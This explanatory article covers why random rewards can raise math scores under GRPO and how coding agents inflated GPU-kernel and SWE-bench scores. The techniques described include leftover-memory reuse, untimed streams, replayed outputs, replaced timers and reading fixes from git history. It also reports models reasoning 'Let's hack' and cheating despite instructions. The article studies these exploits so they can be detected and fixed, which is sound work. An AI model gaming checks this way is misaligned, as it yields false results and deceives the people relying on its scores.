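GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, so when rewards are random, a right answer is as likely to be pushed down as up, and its average advantage is zero. This is true even if most of the model's answers are right, because most of the penalised answers are then right as well. The high share of right answers among those rewarded therefore doesn't explain why random rewards help.

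Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey research on faulty graders that leads to the same expectation. In that research, a grader's errors shrink the useful signal by a factor of:

*J* = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of right answers rejected)

For a fair coin, *J* = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the theory predicts aimless drift.

### Python that nobody runs

Shao and colleagues looked for something Qwen2.5-Math-7B did that the other models didn't, and found that it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it couldn't run the code. It also predicted the code's output, often correctly. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it.

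Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If answers with and without code had each kept their original accuracy, that shift alone would have raised overall accuracy by 10 percentage points, to about 59.5%. This estimate is rough, because the model may use code on easier problems, but it suggests that the switch to code explains about half of the improvement.

A test without any training supports this. Shao and colleagues made the model begin every answer with a sentence saying it would use Python, and its accuracy rose to 64.4%. The same sentence cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Strengthening a model's most common approach helps only if that approach works well. A version of OLMo2-7B fine-tuned on example answers already wrote code 98% of the time, but was right less often with code (21%) than without it (40%).

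Code explains only part of the gain. When the researchers rewarded only responses that had a boxed answer and no Python, the gain disappeared, as they had predicted. But when they rewarded particular wrong answers, again only in responses without Python, the gain on MATH-500 remained. Avoiding repetition was another habit that was easy to strengthen, and rewarding it also raised the model's scores.

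### How clipping could favour old habits

Updates from random rewards should average to zero, so they shouldn't strengthen any particular behavior. Shao and colleagues think that clipping biases the updates towards whatever the model already tends to do.

Suppose the coin gives a token an advantage of +1 or −1 with equal probability. While *r* is between 0.8 and 1.2, the two pushes cancel on average. If *r* has risen above 1.2, clipping removes the upward push but leaves the downward one. If *r* has fallen below 0.8, only the upward push remains. The average push on the token's probability is therefore:

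- upward if *r* is below 0.8
- zero if *r* is between 0.8 and 1.2
- downward if *r* is above 1.2

Clipping tends to keep a token with a probability of 0.5 between 0.4 and 0.6 until the model writes its next batch of answers. For a token at 0.9, the limits are 0.72 and 1.08. A probability can't exceed 1, so clipping can push this token back up after a fall but never down after a rise. An unlikely token, at 0.02, reaches its upper limit at only 0.024. Over many batches, likely tokens should become more likely, which should strengthen the model's existing tendencies.

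The experiments partly fit this account. With clipping, the average probability of the tokens the model chose rose during training, and the model used code more often. Without clipping, the probability stayed roughly level and accuracy did not reliably improve.

Shao and colleagues avoided clipping in three ways, though, and none of them isolates its effect. In two, they changed the batch sizes so that the model made only one update per batch of answers, and so one-eighth as many updates in total. Those models may have failed to improve because they had less training. In the third, they removed the clipping limit, and the results became erratic, with some runs reaching high accuracy. So clipping can't be necessary for improvement, even if it makes improvement more likely.

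### Test problems the model had seen

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest memorization as another reason why Qwen's likeliest answers are often right. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

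One problem asks how many whole numbers *n* > 1 make 2<sup>24</sup> a perfect *n*th power. A related model, Qwen2.5-7B, received only the opening words, up to "*n* > 1 is". It completed the question exactly and answered it correctly (7). A model could not work out the missing number, 2<sup>24</sup>, through mathematical ability.

LiveMathBench is a set of problems released in 2025, after Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When these problems were truncated, the model completed none of them and answered 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in the model's training data.

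To see whether random rewards help where memory can't, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations, each with 5 or 10 steps. They trained the model on 700 problems of each length and tested it on 300 others. The answers have many decimal places, so an exact match is rare, and the researchers gave partial credit for coming close:

reward = 1 − ½ × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − ½ × min(|*a* − *b*| / |*b*|, 1)

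Here *a* is the model's answer and *b* is the right one (a tiny constant added to |*b*| prevents division by zero). The model improved steadily with this reward. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and any small improvement on the 5-step problems faded on the 10-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones quickly ruined the model's performance.

The memorisation and clipping explanations fit together well. According to Wu and colleagues, the model gives memorised answers a high probability, where clipping's upper limit has no effect. In the 10-step calculations, a typical token has a probability of about 0.5, and clipping keeps it from changing much. Random rewards would then help the model recall memorised answers but not solve new calculations.

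*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a related pattern in models rewarded for wrong answers. During training, Qwen2.5-Math assigned increasing probability to the target answers to MATH-500 problems, but decreasing probability to the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo assigned decreasing probability to both. The Qwen2.5-Math result would be expected if training brought out stored answers while damaging the model's general command of language.

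Still, fresh arithmetic is also a different kind of problem from those in MATH-500. If nobody runs the code, writing Python helps much less with a long sum than with a word problem, so the failure on new sums could also mean that the model had no helpful habit to strengthen. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it couldn't do by reciting answers. It may have memorised methods as well as answers.

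Their results on two years of the AIME, an American school competition, do point towards memorisation. Random rewards raised the score on the 2024 papers by 10.2 points. On the 2025 papers, which were written after the model's release, all the flawed rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each year has only 30 problems, so these figures are rough.

### A low starting score

Part of the gain may come from a poor choice of prompt. Wu and colleagues found that, before reinforcement learning, Qwen models did much worse on MATH-500 with the official chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message, than without it. They conclude that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning comes from adapting to the template.

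Training on random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to about 70.8%. Shao and colleagues found that the model scored 68.8% without this training when they put a passage of meaningless lorem ipsum before each question. Randomly chosen passages didn't always help, so this result may be partly luck, but it shows that most of the improvement was available without changing the model's weights.

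Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that before anyone claims reinforcement learning improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least outperform the original model given a few solved examples in its prompt. This seems right, because a gain of 21 points over the original model with a bad prompt may shrink to two or three points when the original model has a good one.

### Is the clipping bias too small?

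In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the coin-toss training with the same main settings and got nearly the opposite result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it.

They also measured how often clipping took effect, and it never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. From this and the other settings, they calculated that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They conclude that the bias is too small to teach the model anything.

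The comparison of sizes is weaker evidence against the clipping account than it looks. The ordinary part is as likely to push one way as the other, so its total over *n* updates grows only in proportion to √*n*, while a steady bias grows in proportion to *n*. If the correction always pushed the same way, it would match the ordinary part's total after 17<sup>2</sup>, or about 290, updates, and a typical run has more than that. But the correction pushes different tokens in different directions, so this calculation doesn't show that the clipping account is right. The runs that improved without clipping are much better evidence against it.

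Chen and colleagues argue that clipping has a different role, which is to lower the model's *entropy*, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over possible answers. In their runs, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. They show that, for a choice between two options, random updates tend to even out the probabilities if one option is already above about 82%. This helps explain the rise, because Qwen is very sure of most of its tokens.

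Accuracy could improve whether entropy rose or fell, so greater confidence can't fully explain the gains. Confidence helps if the model's most probable answers are right. When Chen and colleagues switched to harder training problems from past AIME papers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated over 20 passes through the data without improving much. QwQ-32B, a larger and stronger model, improved on the same problems.

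A Llama model trained on the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, also improved with random rewards. Without clipping, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before the updates became too large and training broke down. It also improved with clipping. The earlier failures with Llama may have come from weakness at maths rather than anything particular to that family. These results don't rule out memorisation, because Chen and colleagues note signs that both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 had been trained on MATH-500. But a smaller Qwen maths model, probably also trained on those problems, gained much less, so prior exposure isn't enough to produce a large gain.

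To explain why strong models do better, they calculate how much useful push the right answers lose when a coin replaces the correct reward. With *c* right answers in a group of 16, the average loss is:

*c* × (16 − *c*) / 16

This is 4 when half the answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are, so strong models lose less and should train more smoothly. But the formula also gives 1.75 when only 2 answers are right. Chen and colleagues add that in stronger models a smaller share of the loss comes from rewarding wrong answers. The calculation explains why random rewards might do a strong model little harm, but not why they would improve it.

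### Random rewards as a test of what a model can do

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use training on random rewards as a measuring tool. They prove that a random reward carries zero bits of information about which answers are correct. If the answer key were swapped for a different one, training would proceed the same way. Any improvement must therefore come from something other than the reward, such as abilities the model already has.

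Mao and colleagues used OLMo-2, whose makers published copies saved at many points during its original training. That training had a long stage, mostly on web pages, and a shorter stage on selected, higher-quality text. The team gave each copy 500 steps of reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic word problems, which the model could not have memorised.

A copy from early in the first stage hardly improved with any reward, gaining 0.4 points with correct rewards and 0.5 with random ones. A copy from the end of that stage started at 2.5% and gained 79.5 points with correct rewards, but only 4.3 with random ones. A copy from just after the start of the second stage began at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points with random rewards. Four of its eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

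Mao and colleagues call these three stages dormant, receptive and "autodidactic", or self-taught. The third name overstates the effect. Across twelve copies from the second stage, the average gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and it was above 10 for only three. The large gains are real, and memorised answers can't explain them because the problems were fresh, but more training doesn't reliably produce them.

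Another experiment tested whether the quality of a model's own answers decides how much it gains, as Chen and colleagues had proposed. Mao and colleagues collected answers from two copies of OLMo-2, one from the end of the first stage and one from just after the start of the second. They then trained both copies on exactly the same answers with exactly the same coin tosses, 16 times for each combination:

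| Who wrote the answers | Average gain of the earlier copy | Average gain of the later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later copy | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

Better answers helped both copies, but the later copy gained more from either set. In its best run, the later copy went from 13.5% to 80.0% when trained on answers written by the earlier copy. The earlier copy never got above 9.5% when trained on those same answers. The difference must therefore depend on the model being trained as well as on the answers.

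Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. They trained a later copy of OLMo-2 on these prompts with random rewards, then tested it on real problems. Its accuracy rose from 20.5% to as high as 68.5% in the best run. When they removed the instruction, leaving only random tokens, no run got above 23%.

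A model can't learn arithmetic from a prompt that contains no arithmetic problem, so the training must have changed how the model responds to the instruction. Perhaps the model now writes out its steps more consistently or finishes with an answer in the right format. Mao and colleagues accept that the change may be this shallow, which would fit the chat template's effect on Qwen.

However, the 68.5% is the best of 32 runs, and choosing the best run by its test score lets the correct answers influence the result. That choice supplies up to five bits of information, which is far too little to teach arithmetic but enough to pick out a run whose random drift happened to raise its score. The comparison with the bare random tokens is still fair, because there were 32 runs of those too.

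*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) suggests that the range of questions also matters. Random rewards can strengthen the behaviour a model uses for maths if all the training questions are about maths and the model usually gets them right. When the questions cover many subjects, the rewards strengthen arbitrary behaviours and the model starts to unlearn what it knew. The paper reports that random rewards don't raise the scores of OLMo 3, a newer model, but Mao and colleagues saw large gains in some late copies of it. They used different tests, and their results varied so much between runs that both findings could be right.

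### Lucky guesses with a correct grader

Chance can distort training even when the grader makes no mistakes. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that a model can guess the right answer, and that GRPO sometimes gives such guesses a very large weight.

With a reward for right answers only, the advantage of a right answer simplifies to:

√(number of wrong answers / number of right answers)

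If 8 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1. If only one is right, its advantage is √15, or about 3.87. The larger advantage makes sense when the answer is hard to guess, because a rare success probably contains good reasoning. But on a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing would produce four right answers out of 16 on average. One right answer is then worse than chance, yet it still gets an advantage of 3.87.

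Suppose the model works out the answer 10% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four options at random. Correct guesses then make up 22.5% of all attempts and more than two thirds of the rewarded answers. Training reinforces whatever the model wrote before those guesses, including bad reasoning.

The problem is probably smaller in ordinary maths training. Wang and colleagues classify 55.95% of the problems in a common training set as having a limited range of possible answers, but they count the whole numbers from −100 to 100 as one such range. By their figures, picking an answer at random from each range would be right on only about 1.5% of all the problems. Real guesses would do somewhat better, since small numbers are common answers.

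Their remedy, SignBalance, gives every right answer the same weight, however rare it is. Wrong answers share an equal total weight in the opposite direction:

right answer: +*c*; wrong answer: −*c* × (number right / number wrong)

In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, SignBalance raised the average score on eight maths tests from 34.24% with GRPO to 36.61%. Most of the improvement came on tests with few possible answers, such as AQuA, where the score rose from 29.53% to 35.43%. On MATH-500 the score fell from 56.6% to 53.6%, which suggests that extra weight for rare successes helps when guessing is hard. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, averaged 36.27%, so SignBalance's overall advantage is slight.

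### Taught or already present

A model that improves under random rewards can't have learned the skill from those rewards. The ability must have come from the original training, with some help from the prompts and perhaps from the choice of which run to report. In their revised paper, Shao and colleagues say that such gains in Qwen do not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

A model that fails to improve under random rewards may still have the skill being tested, because the random updates may only have drifted the wrong way. Some later copies of OLMo-2 got worse under random rewards, although an earlier copy had improved a great deal, and it seems unlikely that the model had lost its arithmetic in between.

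A run with random rewards is therefore most useful as a comparison for a run with correct ones. Correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, but that was only 7.7 points more than random rewards did, so the total gain greatly overstates the effect of rewarding correct answers. The advantage of correct rewards was clearer on problems the model couldn't have seen, such as the 2025 AIME papers. On Wu and colleagues' new arithmetic problems, the model trained with correct rewards outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the original model.

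Correct rewards can make a large difference even when the model already has most of the skill. At the end of its first training stage, OLMo-2 could solve 2.5% of the word problems, and 500 steps with correct rewards brought it to about 82%. The same 500 steps did almost nothing for the early copy. The later copy must already have had most of what it needed, and the correct rewards determined which of its many ways of answering training kept.

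## Coding agents that score through leftover memory and unmeasured time

Coding agents are language models that write and run programs. Some have earned high scores on programming tests without doing the work. Unlike random rewards, these scores were meant to measure the right thing, but the evaluator measured it wrongly. The clearest examples come from a task in which an agent must make a program for a graphics processor (GPU) run faster without changing its output.

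Most neural networks run on GPUs, and engineers call the programs that run there kernels. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, has 250 kernel-writing tasks. Each provides a reference program written with PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks, and the agent writes a replacement. An evaluator runs both on the same random inputs, checks that the outputs agree to within a small tolerance, and calculates:

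speedup = running time of the reference ÷ running time of the replacement

The designers wanted agents to do the same computation more efficiently. But the evaluator only checks the numbers in the output's memory and reads a clock twice, so a program can score well without computing anything while the clock is running.

### An answer left in memory

Suppose the task is to double the numbers 4, 7 and 1.

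1. The reference program asks for space for three numbers. The allocator, which manages the GPU's memory, assigns it a block, and the program writes 8, 14 and 2 there.
2. The evaluator saves a copy of the answer and frees the block. Freeing only marks the block as available. Nothing erases the numbers, because erasing takes time and the next program normally overwrites them anyway.
3. The replacement asks for space for its own three numbers. The allocator looks for a free block of the right size and assigns the one that the reference has just used.
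4. The replacement returns this block without writing anything in it. The evaluator finds 8, 14 and 2, compares them with its copy, and accepts the answer.

A program that does nothing finishes almost instantly, so its speedup is very large. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a version that uses `torch.empty`, a PyTorch command that reserves memory without setting its contents. *KernelBench v0.1*, from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists such do-nothing kernels among the common exploits the lab has seen.

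This leak carries the whole answer, which is about 268 million bits for a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each. Testing on more random inputs doesn't help if the reference runs first each time, because each run leaves the new answer in memory.

The simplest fix is to keep the reference output's memory reserved until the comparison is over, so the allocator can't reassign it. Running the replacement first on each new input also works, because the reference output doesn't exist yet. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes protection against reusing reference outputs among its safeguards.

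The Stanford team also recommends comparing each running time with the shortest time the hardware allows. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An NVIDIA H100 GPU can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second, so the multiplication needs at least 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, but this can happen during the calculation, so it doesn't raise the minimum. A program with a much shorter recorded time hasn't done the multiplication. This check catches a program that does nothing, whatever trick it uses, but it can miss a slow program that skips only part of the work.

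### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced a system called the AI CUDA Engineer (CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs). Language models proposed kernels, an evaluator tested them, and the fastest that passed served as examples for the next round. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, a Hackster article, the company said its kernels could run 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch.

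A Twitter user, @main_horse, tested the published kernels and found that the system had cheated. Sakana apologised and said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases". The company's revised report, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), says this happened in "a small percentage of cases" and that the team has made the evaluator more robust. Neither account explains the exploit step by step. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* traces it to the freed block of memory, in a kernel for multiplying triangular matrices.

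The revised results are much more modest than those announced. The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, and the median speedup over all 250 was 1.34x.

The revised report still gives speedups of 50 times or more for a few operations, including multiplication by a diagonal matrix, a square table whose entries are all zero except along its main diagonal. This speedup comes from skipping the zeros and doesn't rely on leftover memory. The reference program multiplies the zeros too, so it needs *N*<sup>2</sup>*M* multiplications for an *N* by *N* diagonal matrix and an *N* by *M* table, while skipping them takes only *NM*. The answer is right for every input, so the speedup is real, but it mostly shows that the reference was slow.

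### Work that the clock misses

A GPU works through queues of jobs, called streams, while the main program keeps running. To time a kernel, KernelBench's evaluator put a start marker in the default stream, then called the replacement program, then put an end marker in the same stream. The GPU recorded the time when it reached each marker.

A program can avoid this clock by putting its work in a second stream. Suppose the replacement and the reference each take 5 milliseconds. The default stream has nothing between its two markers, so the GPU reaches the end marker after, say, 0.02 milliseconds. The evaluator then waits for every stream to finish before it checks the answer, so the answer is complete and correct. The reported speedup is 250 times, although the replacement is no faster than the reference.

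In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write GPU kernels, with the speedup as its reward. In their first version, 82 of the 250 programs ran work on extra streams that the timer didn't measure, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. They report that changing the instructions in the prompt wasn't enough to stop this. They fixed the measurement by making the default stream wait for all the others before it records the end time.

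*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built at NVIDIA, is stricter and forbids extra streams altogether. This also rules out some legitimate programs that use several streams to run independent jobs at once, though the team thinks the rule has little effect on the large kernels it cares about.

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs the kernel inside a complete language model and measures time from a separate process that the program can't reach. It records how long the model takes to produce its first token and each later one. Work hidden in another stream then either delays the tokens or finishes too late and makes them wrong.

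A program can also lower its measured time by postponing the work. In one case that Li and colleagues describe, the program returned a placeholder that looked like a table of numbers but did the multiplication only when the evaluator compared it with the reference, after the timing had ended. They now require the program to return an ordinary PyTorch table with memory already assigned to it.

Some speedups were misleading even without a trick, because dozens of KernelBench tasks ran in a few microseconds and the measured time was largely the overhead of starting a kernel. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged these tasks. The running time of one, which replaces negative numbers with zero, rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

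### Replayed results

Evaluators run each kernel many times because a single timing is unreliable. SOL-ExecBench makes 10 untimed runs followed by 50 timed ones, and repeats this three times. If the input never changes, a kernel can compute the answer during the untimed runs, store it, and return the stored copy during the timed runs. If the calculation takes 5 milliseconds and the lookup takes 0.01 milliseconds, the kernel appears to run 500 times as fast.

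*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports several implausibly large speedups of this kind from agents that could read the whole project's code. The researchers then banned storing results between runs.

To reuse a stored answer, a program has to recognise an input it has already processed. Li and colleagues found programs that recognised inputs by their memory address. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues copy the inputs before every timed run and shift their address by 256 bytes each time. The copies contain the same numbers, so a program could still recognise them by their contents, and the team uses a language model to check the code for this. Drawing new random numbers for each timed run would also help, because the stored answers would then be wrong.

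But a wrong answer can still pass if the correctness check is too loose. Li and colleagues found a few cases where a program returned the stored answer to a different input and the evaluator accepted it. The check typically accepts an output if, for every number:

|output − reference| ≤ fixed tolerance + relative tolerance × |reference|

An output of all zeros passes a test with a fixed tolerance of 0.01 if every correct number lies between −0.01 and 0.01. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that zeros passed on 4 of 60 single-operation KernelBench tasks. Zeros also passed on a more complicated task that subtracted each group's average from its numbers and later averaged the results, which gives almost exactly zero whatever the input.

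### The submissions that SOL-ExecBench rejected

Lin and colleagues ran their own optimising agents on all 235 problems in SOL-ExecBench and rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, for using exploits.

| Type | What the program did | Rejected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Calculated with 16-bit numbers where the task specified 32-bit ones | 259 | Tighter tolerances |
| Altered timer | Replaced a timing function, for example to report a shorter time | 134 | Check that the function's memory address hasn't changed |
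| Extra stream | Put work where the clock didn't record it | 100 | Forbid extra streams |
| Replayed output | Returned a stored answer during timed runs | 67 | Copy inputs to new addresses |
| Other | Mostly other ways of hiding work, or skipping it after the first check | 29 | Various, including counting active threads |

The largest group, which uses fewer bits, is also the most debatable, because engineers often do this to save time. Lin and colleagues allow it when the input and output formats match and the answer stays within tight limits. Without this group, 330 submissions remain, or about 8%. The second-largest group is less debatable, because replacing the timer doesn't make a kernel faster.

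Leftover memory isn't a separate type in these figures, probably because the evaluator prepares the reference outputs separately and runs each submission in its own process.

The 14.5% is the share that the team flagged using automatic checks and a language model that reviewed the code. It excludes exploits that passed both and may include some legitimate programs. The 589 cases aren't independent discoveries, because agents made repeated attempts at the same problems and could build on solutions accepted in earlier rounds.

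### Finding the fix in a repository's history

Coding agents can also find an answer that somebody forgot to remove. In SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, an agent must fix a known bug in a real software project, and the project's own tests determine whether it has succeeded.

Software projects usually use Git to store successive versions of their code. To set up a task, the benchmark's designers return the files to how they were before a human developer fixed the bug. But if the Git history still includes later versions, an agent can list them and read the developer's fix. NIST, the US standards agency, reported in November 2025 that users of SWE-bench Verified had found agents getting information about a project's future this way.

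The fix is to delete every stored version later than the task's starting point, along with any labels that lead to one. Deleting the entire history would be simpler, but it would also remove the earlier versions, which human developers legitimately use to understand a bug.

An agent with internet access may find the same fix online. In an audit described in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), the coding tool company Cursor used a language model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of this kind. The model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. This figure depends on the model's judgement, and Rogero doesn't break it down by where the solutions came from. It still suggests that success on such a test may reflect an agent's ability to search more than its ability to repair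 software.

### Accident or deliberate search

A search that keeps whatever scores best can find an exploit by accident, as Bird and Layzell's did when it produced circuits that amplified radio signals. A kernel that computes nothing because of a bug is normally useless, but if the evaluator leaves the right answer in memory, the kernel passes faster than any other and the search keeps it.

Wafer, a start-up that tests kernels written by language models, describes a kernel that used more of the GPU's fast shared memory than was available, apparently by accident, and read whatever was stored beyond the limit. Wafer now runs each kernel more than once and requires exactly the same output every time. The faulty kernel fails this test because the data beyond the limit changes between runs.

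One exploit that Lin and colleagues found may have been accidental. A program can record a sequence of GPU jobs once and then replay the recording with little overhead. In one submission, the kernel ran in a different stream from the one being recorded. It produced the right answer during recording, but the recording was empty, so the timed replays did nothing. Lin and colleagues call this "particularly sophisticated", but it is also easy to forget to tell a kernel which stream to use.

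*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compares agents' scores on visible tests, which they could use, and on held-out tests. The share of cases where only the visible score improved rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% after 100. This doesn't settle whether the agents were lucky or found faults to exploit, because more attempts give them more chances to do either. Some of these cases may also be ordinary overfitting, where a program really is faster but only on the visible tests.

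Other evidence does show that some agents look for exploits. A program that replaces the timer is hard to write by accident. Rogero quotes reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training. One model planned to return success without running the required code and concluded, "Let's hack." He also cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of the episodes with exploits included an explicit rationale for them.

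Instructions didn't reliably prevent this behaviour in tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Rogero reproduces its results for one task, on which a model exploited the scoring in 80% of attempts with the original prompt. The rate was still 80% when the prompt asked the model not to cheat, 70% when it asked the model not to "reward hack", and 95% when it asked for methods the task's designer likely intended. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, agents tried other commands to get round the block.

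For most kernels, the finished code doesn't show how the agent arrived at it. Extra streams and 16-bit numbers are standard ways to make a GPU program faster. The model that Li and colleagues trained may have first tried extra streams for that reason, then used them more often because of the faulty reward. The model's written reasoning can help, but it may leave out steps, as the experiments with filler tokens showed.

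NIST argues that a model's intentions don't affect whether a test is valid, because a solution the evaluator didn't intend makes the score misleading however the agent found it. That is right about the score, but intentions matter more after a repair, since an agent that is looking for exploits will probably try another one. The Stanford team reports that new exploits, often harder to detect, appear when it closes the known ones, though a blind search with enough attempts could produce the same pattern.

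### Reported speedups after the repairs

After repairing the timing and adding other safeguards, Li and colleagues reported an average speedup of 3.12, down from an apparent 18. The median was only 1.42, so a few very large values raised the average.

Some of those large values come from faults in the tasks. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from Sakana, reports an average speedup of 3.13 on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average fell to 1.49 when the researchers removed the tasks they considered flawed. Of the 19 single-operation tasks they removed, ten had nothing wrong except an inefficient reference program. One of the ten is multiplication by a diagonal matrix, where Li and colleagues present their 64-fold speedup as a success. Both positions are reasonable, because the speedup is real but depends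 on a slow reference.

Researchers also disagree about programs that work only for particular input sizes. Lange and colleagues object that KernelBench tests each kernel with a single configuration, so an agent can write one that is useless for any other. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) argues that whoever writes a fast kernel needs to know the input's dimensions in advance to divide up the work and memory well, and that testing at other sizes would measure robustness instead of speed. A kernel for one fixed size is legitimate if its user knows about the limit, but it has to be tested at other sizes before anyone claims that it speeds up the operation in general.

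Many apparent gains disappear on held-out tests. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* found that 73.8% of KernelBench optimisations improved the visible score but not the held-out one. *KernelBench-Verified* also found that kernels from all seven models it tested were often correct but no faster than PyTorch, though many saved memory.

A real kernel speedup may also make little difference to a complete system. If a kernel accounts for a share *p* of the total running time and becomes *s* times as fast, then:

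overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If a kernel takes up a fifth of the running time, making it 6.6 times as fast makes the whole system only 1.2 times as fast. *FastKernels* (2026) found that speedups of up to 6.6 times for single kernels shrank to at most 1.25 times in complete systems. Only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly in complete systems without changes. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that transformers can gain even less, about 1%, because they spend 80–86% of their time in routines that engineers have already optimised heavily.

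Agents still produce real speedups under stricter testing. Agarwal and colleagues independently checked a leading model's kernels and confirmed speedups on 22 of 56 tasks, with a median of 1.235. Tam and colleagues used GPT-6 Sol to write kernels for 50 complete neural networks and tested them with an evaluator that blocks several known exploits. The agent produced correct replacements that ran faster than ordinary PyTorch for 47 of the networks.

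## What the cases share and how to tell which route a model took

The cases in the table come from very different systems, but in each one, training or testing rewarded a result that something other than the intended mechanism could help produce.

| Case | Intended route | Channel | What it supplied | How it came to light | What closed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | Attach fine details to coarser shapes | Borders, pixel noise, traces of the pixel grid | Position | Hair stayed at the same pixels when the head moved | Wider canvas, stronger filters, no pixel noise |
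| Stable Diffusion | Take brightness from the prompt | Trace of the picture in the noisiest training input | Part of the answer, in training only | Pictures always had medium brightness | Pure noise at the last step |
| Image classifiers | Recognise objects the same way everywhere | Zeros round the picture | Position | A probe found coordinates even in all-black pictures | Reflection padding, for the most part |
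| Patch prediction | Recognise parts of objects | Colour fringes from the lens | Position, which was the answer | The network matched unrelated patches from the same place | Removing green–magenta colour |
| CycleGAN | Show the photograph's content in the map | Faint pattern in the map | The answer | Rebuilt photographs had details missing from the map | A filter, in a later system for microscope images |
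| MoCo | Recognise two views of one picture | Batch statistics | The answer | Near-perfect training accuracy but poor features | Shuffling pictures among GPUs |
| Expert-choice language models | Predict each word from earlier ones | Competition for experts | Part of the answer | Abnormally low training loss with small chunks | Routing that uses no later words |
| Filler tokens | Work out the answer without extra room, or in writing | Dots or numbers before the answer | Working space | Accuracy rose with filler | Nothing; the space is useful |
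| Random rewards | Learn from which answers are right | Perhaps a bias in the update rule | A push towards existing habits | Coin tosses raised test scores | Nothing; new test problems expose it |
| GPU kernels | Do the same computation faster | Freed memory, untimed streams | The answer, or free time | Outsiders tested the kernels; speedups were implausible | Reserving the memory, timing every stream |

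### What each kind of channel does to a score

If a channel supplies the whole answer, the score is meaningless. For example, a kernel that returns leftover memory gets full marks but can't do the calculation. A partial leak, such as the one through expert-choice routing, inflates the score, and evaluators have to measure by how much.

Working space leaves the score intact, because a model that solves more equations after a row of dots really does solve them.

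Using position can defeat the purpose of a task or be a legitimate way to solve it. In patch prediction, position was the answer the model had to work out, so color fringes that revealed it defeated the purpose. In street scenes, position is a fair clue because the road is usually at the bottom of the image. A model trained with random rewards may really have improved, but it would be a mistake to attribute the improvement to the reward.

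It also matters whether the channel is still available when people use the model. Filler remains available. Stable Diffusion's noise contained a trace of the picture during training but not during generation, so the model failed on dark scenes. Saving the map as a JPEG destroys CycleGAN's hidden pattern.

### Five tests

The obvious experiment is to remove the side channel, which tests whether the behaviour needs it. Restoring the channel to a run that lacks it tests whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back. Neither result implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) draw this distinction for parts of a network in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to replacing a network's internal values, but the same logic applies to side channels.

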